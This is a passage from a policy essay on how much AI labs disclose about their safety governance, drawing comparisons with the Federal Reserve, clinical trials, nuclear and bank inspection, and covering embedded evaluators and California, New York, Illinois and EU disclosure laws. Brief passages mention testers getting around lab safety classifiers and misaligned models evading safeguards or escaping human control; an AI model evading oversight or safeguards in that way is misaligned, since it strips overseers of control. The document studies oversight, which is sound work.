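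Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is a little too strong, because California and the EU now require some incident reports and protect some whistleblowers. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, summarize these rules for lab staff. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, uses the OpenAI dismissals as evidence against self-regulation, but he works for AIWI and was already committed to that position.

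The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. That concern is a reason to limit what employees may disclose and to whom, but it doesn't justify hiding the name of the body that hears their complaints.

### Is private reporting enough?

A lab might accept that overseers need these facts but prefer to give them only to regulators or its own directors. This works well for some information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the classifiers that help block dangerous uses of their models. The testers found ways around the classifiers, and the companies used the results to strengthen their defenses. Publishing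 the flaws before the companies had fixed them would have helped attackers. The testers also didn't have to rely on the companies' descriptions, because they could try to break the classifiers themselves.

Private reporting can be enough if the recipient can check the information independently, knows what the lab is supposed to do and has the power to respond. Embedded evaluators, who have staff-like access to a lab, may meet the first condition. For models that labs use internally, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the public summaries, including of how employees can report incidents, and giving regulators and trusted outsiders the sensitive details.

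In 2022, OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but had little independent information. McCauley heard about the India test only because an employee happened to mention it. She testified that the nonprofit structure relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed. More reports would not have fixed this if Altman had controlled their contents.

Regulators can have the same problem. California requires large developers to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice specifies what information about those models a company must disclose. A lab could submit its summary on time without mentioning that an executive had overruled the safety staff.

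Overseers who can see the rules in private also rely on tips, and secrecy makes tips less likely. California's attorney general is entitled to see the contract that gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee its approval right. If OpenAI launched a model without the required consent, the attorney general would know the rule but might not hear about the breach, and an employee who had not seen the contract might not realize that anything was wrong. The employee who approached McCauley recognized the India test as a breach because people at OpenAI knew that the safety board was supposed to approve a model first. OpenAI could publish the contract's approval requirement without revealing any test results, and its staff would then know when to call the attorney general.

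## When is confidentiality justified?

Labs have some good reasons for keeping governance facts from the public. Committees argue more freely in private, reviewers may face threats, and a full account of a safety decision could help a thief, a competitor or someone suing the lab. But most of these reasons apply much more to what a governance body decided and why than to whether it exists, what its powers are and who can overrule it.

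### Frank deliberation

Committee members may not voice tentative doubts if they expect to see them in the press. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1993 he feared that if the Fed soon published its policymakers' private discussions, they would stop debating and read out bland statements.

The economist Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) models when this fear is justified. In the model, an expert makes a decision on someone else's behalf and wants to seem able. Revealing how the decision turned out helps, because the expert then looks good by being right. But revealing what the expert did can do harm, because the expert may ignore private evidence and do whatever people expect an able expert to do.

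Suppose that 70 percent of new models are safe. Half of reviewers always judge a model correctly, the other half are right only 50 percent of the time, and nobody knows which kind a given reviewer is. A reviewer whose evidence points to danger should report it, because she will be right 56 percent of the time.

If the public sees only a reviewer's verdict, however, honestly saying "dangerous" hurts her reputation. Able reviewers say "safe" 70 percent of the time and weak ones 50 percent, so a reviewer who says "safe" has a 58 percent chance of being able, against 38 percent for one who says "dangerous". If all reviewers respond by always saying "safe", they are right 70 percent of the time instead of 75, and they catch none of the dangerous models instead of three-quarters of them. Their verdicts also no longer help anyone tell able reviewers from weak ones.

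Now suppose the public learns whether each verdict was right. A reviewer who was right has a 67 percent chance of being able, while one who was wrong has no chance of being able, so a reviewer does best by following her evidence. Also publishing the verdict at this point does no harm, which is an argument for delaying publication rather than keeping verdicts secret forever.

AI labs can't report what a blocked model would have done, but in this example people only need to see what happens to the models that labs release. A reviewer with evidence of danger can then expect a rating of 38 percent if she blocks the model and 29 percent if she approves it. Prompt accident reports would therefore support honest reviewing, although some dangers might take years to appear.

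### What happened at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provided a rare test of these ideas. Staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members did not know that the Fed kept the transcripts. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers could therefore compare meetings that members thought were private with later ones whose transcripts they knew would be published.

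*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to identify the topics that members discussed, and compared newcomers with veterans. Newcomers still had reputations to make, so they could be expected to respond more strongly to publicity.

The newcomers came better prepared after the change. Relative to veterans, they covered more topics and cited more figures when the committee discussed the state of the economy. But when it debated interest rates, they joined in less and stayed closer to Greenspan's choice of topics. Newcomers' remarks also gained influence over what colleagues talked about later, which suggested to the researchers that the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

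That conclusion is weaker than the other results. Influence over a conversation doesn't show that the committee set interest rates better. In early 1994 the Fed also began announcing its decisions immediately after meetings, so publishing the transcripts was not the only change. Comparing newcomers with veterans reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's interest-rate proposals once they knew about the transcripts. Meade had earlier estimated that members disagreed aloud about 30 percent of the time under Greenspan but cast dissenting votes only about 7.5 percent of the time. Much of the useful argument evidently took place before the vote, so a committee can publish its votes and still keep most of its debate private.

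For an AI lab, this is a good reason to delay publishing who argued what, and perhaps how each person voted. It therefore applies to part of what a body decided and much of its reasoning, but not to the other five kinds of governance fact. Americans knew throughout who sat on the Fed's committee and which members could vote; Greenspan objected to publishing the conversation. OpenAI could name the two models its Safety and Security Committee formally delayed without revealing what anyone said in the meetings.

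### Protecting reviewers

Reviewers may also need protection from people who want a particular result, and medicine goes further than most fields in providing it. In many large clinical trials, an independent data monitoring committee looks at the results while the trial is running and recommends whether to continue, change or stop it. The drug company and the doctors usually can't see how the treatments compare, because patients might drop out if they learned the early results, or investors might trade on them.

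Some trials also keep the committee's members anonymous until the end. The US National Institutes of Health did not publish the names of the board members who monitored several COVID-19 vaccine trials in 2020, although the chair's university revealed his. The board could still correct the public record. In March 2021 it warned that AstraZeneca might have used outdated data in announcing the results of its American trial. A government institute made the warning public within hours, and the company soon lowered its figure for the vaccine's efficacy from 79 to 76 percent.

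Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier note in *How to design an AI ethics board*. The board publishes its members' names, but not which five sat on the panel for a particular case. The panel's draft goes to the whole board for approval, and the published decision includes the reasons and any minority view without names. Critics can therefore check every member's qualifications and conflicts of interest, but can't easily single out one person for an unpopular ruling.

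Meta's method suits AI labs better. A trial committee can stay anonymous partly because its work is temporary, its rules are fixed before the trial starts, and a public regulator later examines the results. A lab's safety committee is permanent, and it may have neither fixed rules nor a regulator examining its results. Anonymity also doesn't protect reviewers from their employer. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are most likely to feel pressure from the chief executive, who appoints them and knows who they are.

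Publishing names can even strengthen reviewers. According to Schuett and colleagues, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the Taser maker, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. A resignation puts much less pressure on a company if nobody knows the person was on the board. Names do attract campaigns, as Google found with its 2019 council, and a specific threat could justify withholding a name. In general, though, the need to protect reviewers justifies keeping only their individual votes confidential. A lab can still publish the reviewers' mandate and who can dismiss or overrule them.

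### Security and commercial secrets

Security is a strong reason to withhold some details of how a lab supervises its own models. Charnock and colleagues say labs should disclose governance information about the models they use internally, including what bad behavior the lab watches for and how it plans to respond. But they warn that details of safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. This is one reason they would give the public only summaries, such as roughly how many employees can use a model and how senior they are.

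The same caution makes sense for staff who can unlock model weights, since thieves might try to bribe or trick them. It is less convincing for the committee that approves releases, because its members don't need passwords. Security therefore justifies withholding parts of a lab's reasons and some operational details of its decisions, but it would justify withholding names only if those people also controlled access to something worth stealing.

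Commercial secrecy mostly concerns timing. If a lab announced that its committee had begun reviewing a model, competitors would learn that the model existed. Charnock and colleagues point out that even disclosing how an internal model relates to a public one could reveal a new training run well before release. They suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay.

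Safety can also be a reason to keep commercial secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a lab revealed that it was moving much more of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel they had to speed up too. This is a serious reason to withhold some of the technical evidence behind a decision, but not to withhold a committee's voting rules.

### Legal exposure

Suppose a lab's reviewers write that a model might help someone attack a hospital, executives approve it anyway, and an attack follows. The hospital's lawyers would want that document as evidence. A lab's own lawyers may therefore advise it to publish as little of its reasoning as possible, and staff may stop putting their worries in writing. The second response is worse for safety because later reviewers can't learn from unrecorded warnings.

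The law has dealt with this problem in other fields without making everything secret. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about the causes of plane crashes, but people suing for damages can't use those conclusions as evidence. American courts also generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent, because that might discourage companies from making improvements. AI labs could reasonably ask for similar protection if they published candid reviews.

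Attorney-client privilege is narrower than companies sometimes imply. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege protects what employees tell the company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. A company may keep a law firm's memo about a launch private, but a committee's vote against the launch does not become privileged because someone told a lawyer about it.

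Legal risk is a reason to withhold some of the reasoning behind a decision, and occasionally the decision itself during a lawsuit. A lab may also fear that publishing a rule will make the lab easier to sue for breaking it, but much of the point of publishing rules is to let others hold the lab to them.

### Candor with inspectors

People who run dangerous facilities may tell an inspector more if the inspector won't publish what they say. The American nuclear industry relies on this idea. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include experts from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. The institute doesn't publish the ratings, but the industry's chief executives see how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer uses the ratings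 to set premiums.

The public Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations its own inspectors at every plant, publishes their findings and can shut a reactor down. Joseph Rees's history *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) shows how the institute's peer pressure became much more effective once the commission had acted against the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The institute had criticized the plant privately for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the commission closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then sent the plant's owner a scathing assessment, which helped to force out the owner's top executives.

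The two bodies also share information. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a campaign group asked for safety reports that the institute had voluntarily given to the commission. A federal appeals court allowed the commission to keep them confidential, partly because companies might otherwise stop volunteering information. The commission, which has legal power over the plants, could still read the reports even though the public could not.

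Government examiners rate American banks from 1 to 5, and a bank may not reveal its rating. One reason is that news of a bad rating could make depositors withdraw their money and cause the failure examiners were trying to prevent. The public can still see the bank's accounts and any formal enforcement orders.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows a risk of keeping supervision confidential. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that supervisors had found serious problems but had not acted forcefully enough. Depositors and investors did not know about the warnings, so they could not press the supervisors to act. But publishing the warnings might have started the run earlier, so the case doesn't settle whether bank ratings should be public.

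The banks' argument is weaker for AI labs, since customers who stop using a chatbot don't make it more dangerous. The need for candor is still a good reason for labs to keep an inspector's detailed findings and employees' interviews private. In both industries, though, the public knows who the regulator is, what it can order and who runs it.

### Embedded evaluators as a middle course

Embedded evaluators are meant to reach a similar compromise at AI labs. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

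Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. On October 15, the update announced the first team of evaluators, from the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

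OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information or delay publication. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

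| Assessor | Access | Subject | Main limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Redactions; limits on using what employees say |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | How well OpenAI tests for deception and similar behavior | Redactions; nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
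| METR, at OpenAI | Versions of a model and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Misaligned behavior that OpenAI's tests may have missed | OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Researchers who study the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training | OpenAI's general terms; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's pledge. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow that and approves which of its staff may take part. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors, but thought the company seemed to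 be retreating from a stronger commitment.

### How much the redactions hide

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both labs in the negotiations sought significant control over publication because they feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One of Reuters' sources pointed out that what a lab considers valuable intellectual property can also be evidence of how risky a model is.

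METR soon encountered this overlap in a report it published in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

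METR was still free to disagree with Anthropic despite the redactions. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A purely internal reviewer could have reached the same view without the public hearing of it.

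Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards because the science of how people might lose control of AI is so young. Experts have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, so an evaluator can't check a lab's claim against an accepted test. If Cotra is right, other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it. Her objection is strongest when the redacted material is about risk, but that is also when labs have the best case for secrecy.

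### Authority and scope

The comparison with bank examiners exaggerates the evaluators' power. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. A bank can't dismiss its examiners and can face legal penalties for ignoring them. If Anthropic ignores METR, METR can embarrass it, or stop working with it and explain why.

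OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted report, and Transluce can bring disputes about access directly to the committee. This gives the committee's part-time members, who have the power to stop a release, some evidence unfiltered by OpenAI's executives. However, the committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, so it can't fully replace an outside regulator.

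None of OpenAI's four agreements appears to cover who makes safety decisions. The company says they cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Apollo's pilot will examine some of OpenAI's procedures and controls, including whether the company could detect a model's harmful reasoning, but not whether executives listen to the people who detect it.

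Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a broader role for embedded evaluators, who would be able to follow decisions about how the company builds and releases models, speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. That would include a good deal of governance. But Anthropic also acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and METR's November publications were about risk, not about who holds power in the company. The threshold dispute came closest to governance, because it concerned whether Anthropic had correctly applied one of its own rules.

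One of OpenAI's rules would cause particular trouble if its assessors examined governance. Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An evaluator can often confirm a claim about a model by running a test, but there may be no test or document to confirm an employee's account of an executive dismissing a safety warning in a meeting. OpenAI could then keep the allegation out of the report by declining to confirm it, and Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

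## What must labs publish by law, and does mandatory disclosure change conduct?

A lab that ends its agreement with an embedded evaluator must still follow the law. By December 2026, California and the European Union had rules in force on how the largest AI developers manage catastrophic risk, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were about to take effect. The American laws require labs to publicly describe their safety governance, but not to say who decides whether to release a model. The European rules require labs to assign responsibility, but labs give the details mainly to officials.

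### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text. Most of the law's duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

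These companies must publish a framework covering ten subjects, such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and incident response. Two directly concern governance. A lab must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe its "internal governance practices" for making sure staff carry out the framework.

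Neither item requires a lab to name the person or committee that makes the decision, or to say who can overrule it. An analysis for the California State Assembly acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A lab could probably comply by writing that senior leaders review every model before release.

Other parts of SB 53 could still bring out facts about governance. A lab that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a lab whose framework named its decision-maker might have to explain replacing that person or body. The law also bars labs from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. When a lab releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the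 other steps it took to satisfy its framework. OpenAI did not have to publish this summary for GPT-6.1 Astra, because the requirement applies only to models that a company deploys.

One of the law's most useful governance rules requires large developers to give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. Employees who file a report get monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except any in which they are accused. OpenAI's directors had no comparable channel in 2022, and one of them heard about the GPT-4 test in India only by chance. Breaking a published framework now violates the law, so an employee could use the channel to report a skipped review, but only if the framework required that review.

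SB 53 followed advice from experts Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach that combined publication with whistleblower protections and independent checks. California adopted the first two but did not require independent checks, so labs only have to describe how they use outside assessors.

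### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). It covers the same ten subjects as California's law but requires labs to describe "in detail" how they handle them (New York State Assembly, 2026). That wording gives officials a better basis for objecting to a vague answer.

New York can also add requirements without passing another law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules. The act lets this office consider further publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Labs could presumably be required to name the body that approves releases.

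In other respects, New York weakened the bill before it became final. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omitted outside audits and whistleblower protections. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. A first violation can now cost a lab up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

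The RAISE Act also requires large developers to tell the state who owns them. A privately held lab must list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5 percent or held one in the previous five years, while a publicly traded lab only has to list owners with at least 50 percent. Anthropic's share sale therefore reduced what the company must report. The office must publish a list of the labs that have filed, but the act doesn't require it to publish the filings.

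On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires annual independent audits. Neither California nor New York requires them, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois law otherwise closely follows the other two states' laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It requires ownership statements from January 1, 2027, and frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028.

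The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to assess a lab's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the rules. Of the three state laws, it comes closest to making a lab reveal who has power over safety. An auditor could report, for example, that the executive in charge of the framework has no authority to delay a launch. But the auditor might assess only the people who implement the framework, who aren't necessarily the people who approve releases.

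The lab chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the lab may forbid it from copying them or taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the lab redact their copy too.

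### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign and has to show compliance in another way.

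The code is much more specific about governance than the American laws. Labs must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing independent assurance that it is effective. They must also give enough resources to the people responsible. The framework must explain how the lab has divided these responsibilities.

Labs that follow the code must give their full framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, according to Stelling and colleagues. The office also receives a report on each model, which Charnock and colleagues note must cover that model's use in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. Labs must publish summaries for the public only if, and to the extent that, publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

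A lab that uses one framework for both jurisdictions may therefore disclose more than either set of rules alone would make public. OpenAI does this, which is how the role of OpenAI Ireland's directors became public.

### The four sets of rules compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
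| What the public sees about governance | How the lab reviews release decisions and carries out its framework | The same subjects, "in detail" | The same subjects as California, plus a redacted audit of internal controls | Summaries, where needed to deal with systemic risk |
| What only officials see | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports; some employee reports | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Same as California | The full framework, including who is responsible for what; model and incident reports |
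| What labs may redact | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other laws protect | Same as California | Same as California, including in the audit report | Public summaries can omit sensitive business information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
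| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Ownership statements in 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

Under the Illinois legislation, a lab can be fined for failing to get an audit. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. The European maximum would be $300 million for a lab with worldwide revenue of $10 billion, so the American fines matter mainly for the publicity they would bring.

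The American rules on redaction are fairly strict. A lab must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. But a lab can leave out information the law never required without marking the omission. If its framework never mentions who sits on its safety committee, readers see no redaction that might make them suspicious.

No state law requires labs to publish most of the seven kinds of governance fact. Labs don't have to list their safety bodies or the bodies' members, say who appoints and removes those members, or disclose how often executives overrule the bodies. The laws do require labs to publish some facts about mandates, decisions and reasons, but only as general descriptions and summaries.

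### What securities law adds

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must disclose much of what the AI laws don't require. They must name their directors, senior executives, members of the main board committees, and anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a class of voting stock. They must also file their charters, describe the board's role in overseeing risk, and warn investors about the main dangers to the business. These rules led to Anthropic's disclosures about its trust and its founders' votes.

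Listed companies must also report some changes quickly. When a chief executive leaves, the company has four business days to report it, but needn't explain why. If a director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement. So if one of the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust resigned in protest at a release, the public would probably learn the reason within a week.

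Securities law protects investors, so it requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. A rule about who can stop a dangerous model may matter greatly to the public but barely affect the share price. Google, for example, was a listed company throughout the years it kept the details of DeepMind's ethics board secret. DeepMind had been a small purchase for a company of Google's size.

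The same problem affects other labs that belong to large companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, has to disclose who controls Alphabet, but not which of Google DeepMind's internal councils approves a model. Securities law barely covers privately held labs such as OpenAI and Mistral. Its ban on fraud applies when they sell stock, but they don't have to publish a prospectus or annual reports.

### Could Congress replace the state laws?

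Two proposals in Congress would override some state AI laws. One is a draft bill that two House members, one from each party, released in June 2026. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that the bill would also write existing federal AI programs into law.

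The House draft would probably block much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both regulate how companies develop their models. Illinois could lose the most, because a three-year ban passed in 2027 would prevent the state's first audits from starting in 2028 as planned.

Senate negotiators considered a stronger bill in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Unlike the three state laws, it would let someone outside the lab change a release decision.

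Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. President Donald Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing after the November midterm elections, although she thinks the results could lead to a federal standard.

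### Do the frameworks say who decides?

OpenAI's frameworks state that the chief executive or a delegate decides, but not that the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. That power appears in the company's memorandum with California.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had taken different approaches before SB 53 took effect. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the "ultimate determination" about whether a model was likely to have crossed a capability threshold and decide questions about its release. Readers could see who ordinarily made these decisions, but not whether the directors could overrule them.

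Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, a model that had reached a dangerous capability level could go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had accepted the case that it was safe. Elsewhere the framework named three councils, joined by "and/or", as examples of bodies that might approve a plan for dealing with such a model, so readers could not tell which had to agree. Either lab's wording would apparently satisfy SB 53, which requires a lab only to describe how it approaches the subject.

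Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025, just before the law took effect, and found them generally weak. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The researchers concluded that the documents were better suited to helping companies develop their own methods than to letting outsiders hold the companies to account.

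They also warned that it was legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework. A dispute over this began within weeks. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity skills as High. The group said that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behavior, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

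The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both its rule and its rating of the model. Outsiders had neither of these when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India. But OpenAI had also written the ambiguous rule and decided what it meant before the release. If a lab can interpret an ambiguous rule in its own favor, the threat of a fine for breaking its framework gives it a reason to write a vague framework.

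### Evidence that disclosure laws can work

Studies of workplace safety give the best evidence that forced disclosure can change what companies do. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Congress then required mining companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public on a government website, so the law mainly put them in front of more people.

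Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. They estimated that the requirement reduced safety citations by 11 percent, injuries by 13 percent and labor productivity by about 0.9 percent. The drop in productivity suggests that the companies made real and somewhat costly changes. However, companies with public investors may have felt more pressure to improve after the explosion even without the requirement.

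This result suggests that it matters where a company discloses a fact, even if the fact is already public. Few people would have thought to look for the terms of Anthropic's trust in a Delaware filing, but investors are much more likely to read a prospectus.

In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied press releases that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing in 2009 about workplaces that had broken safety rules, generally when the penalty was at least $40,000. Workplaces with penalties just above and just below that cutoff should otherwise have been similar, so Johnson could compare what happened at other workplaces near each group.

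After OSHA issued a press release about a workplace, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. Injuries fell too. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The 73 percent figure applies only to those close neighbors, not to all workplaces.

Both studies involved facts that government inspectors had checked. Mines had to disclose the citations themselves, and OSHA wrote the press releases about employers. An AI lab writes its own framework, and California's law doesn't require anyone independent to confirm that the lab follows it. Johnson's results are therefore more relevant to what might happen if an attorney general publicly penalized a lab for breaking its framework. Other labs might then check their own compliance, even though a $1 million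 penalty would be trivial to them.

Researchers will find it hard to test the AI laws the way they have tested disclosure rules for mines and workplaces. There are thousands of mines and workplaces, but only a handful of companies meet the AI laws' revenue and computing thresholds. The laws seem to have changed what labs publish, because several published fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached. There is no comparable evidence that the labs made better decisions about releases.

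### When companies comply without telling people much

Some disclosure laws have had harmful side effects. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery so that patients could choose better surgeons and hospitals. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with patients elsewhere. It found that surgery shifted toward healthier patients, who were less likely to die and raise a surgeon's published death rate. Outcomes for sicker patients worsened, and the researchers concluded that publishing the rates had made patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

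A lab could respond to disclosure in a similar way. If it had to publish how often its safety committee delayed a model, executives might stop sending the committee difficult cases, or members might settle objections informally before a vote. Either would lower the published number without improving safety.

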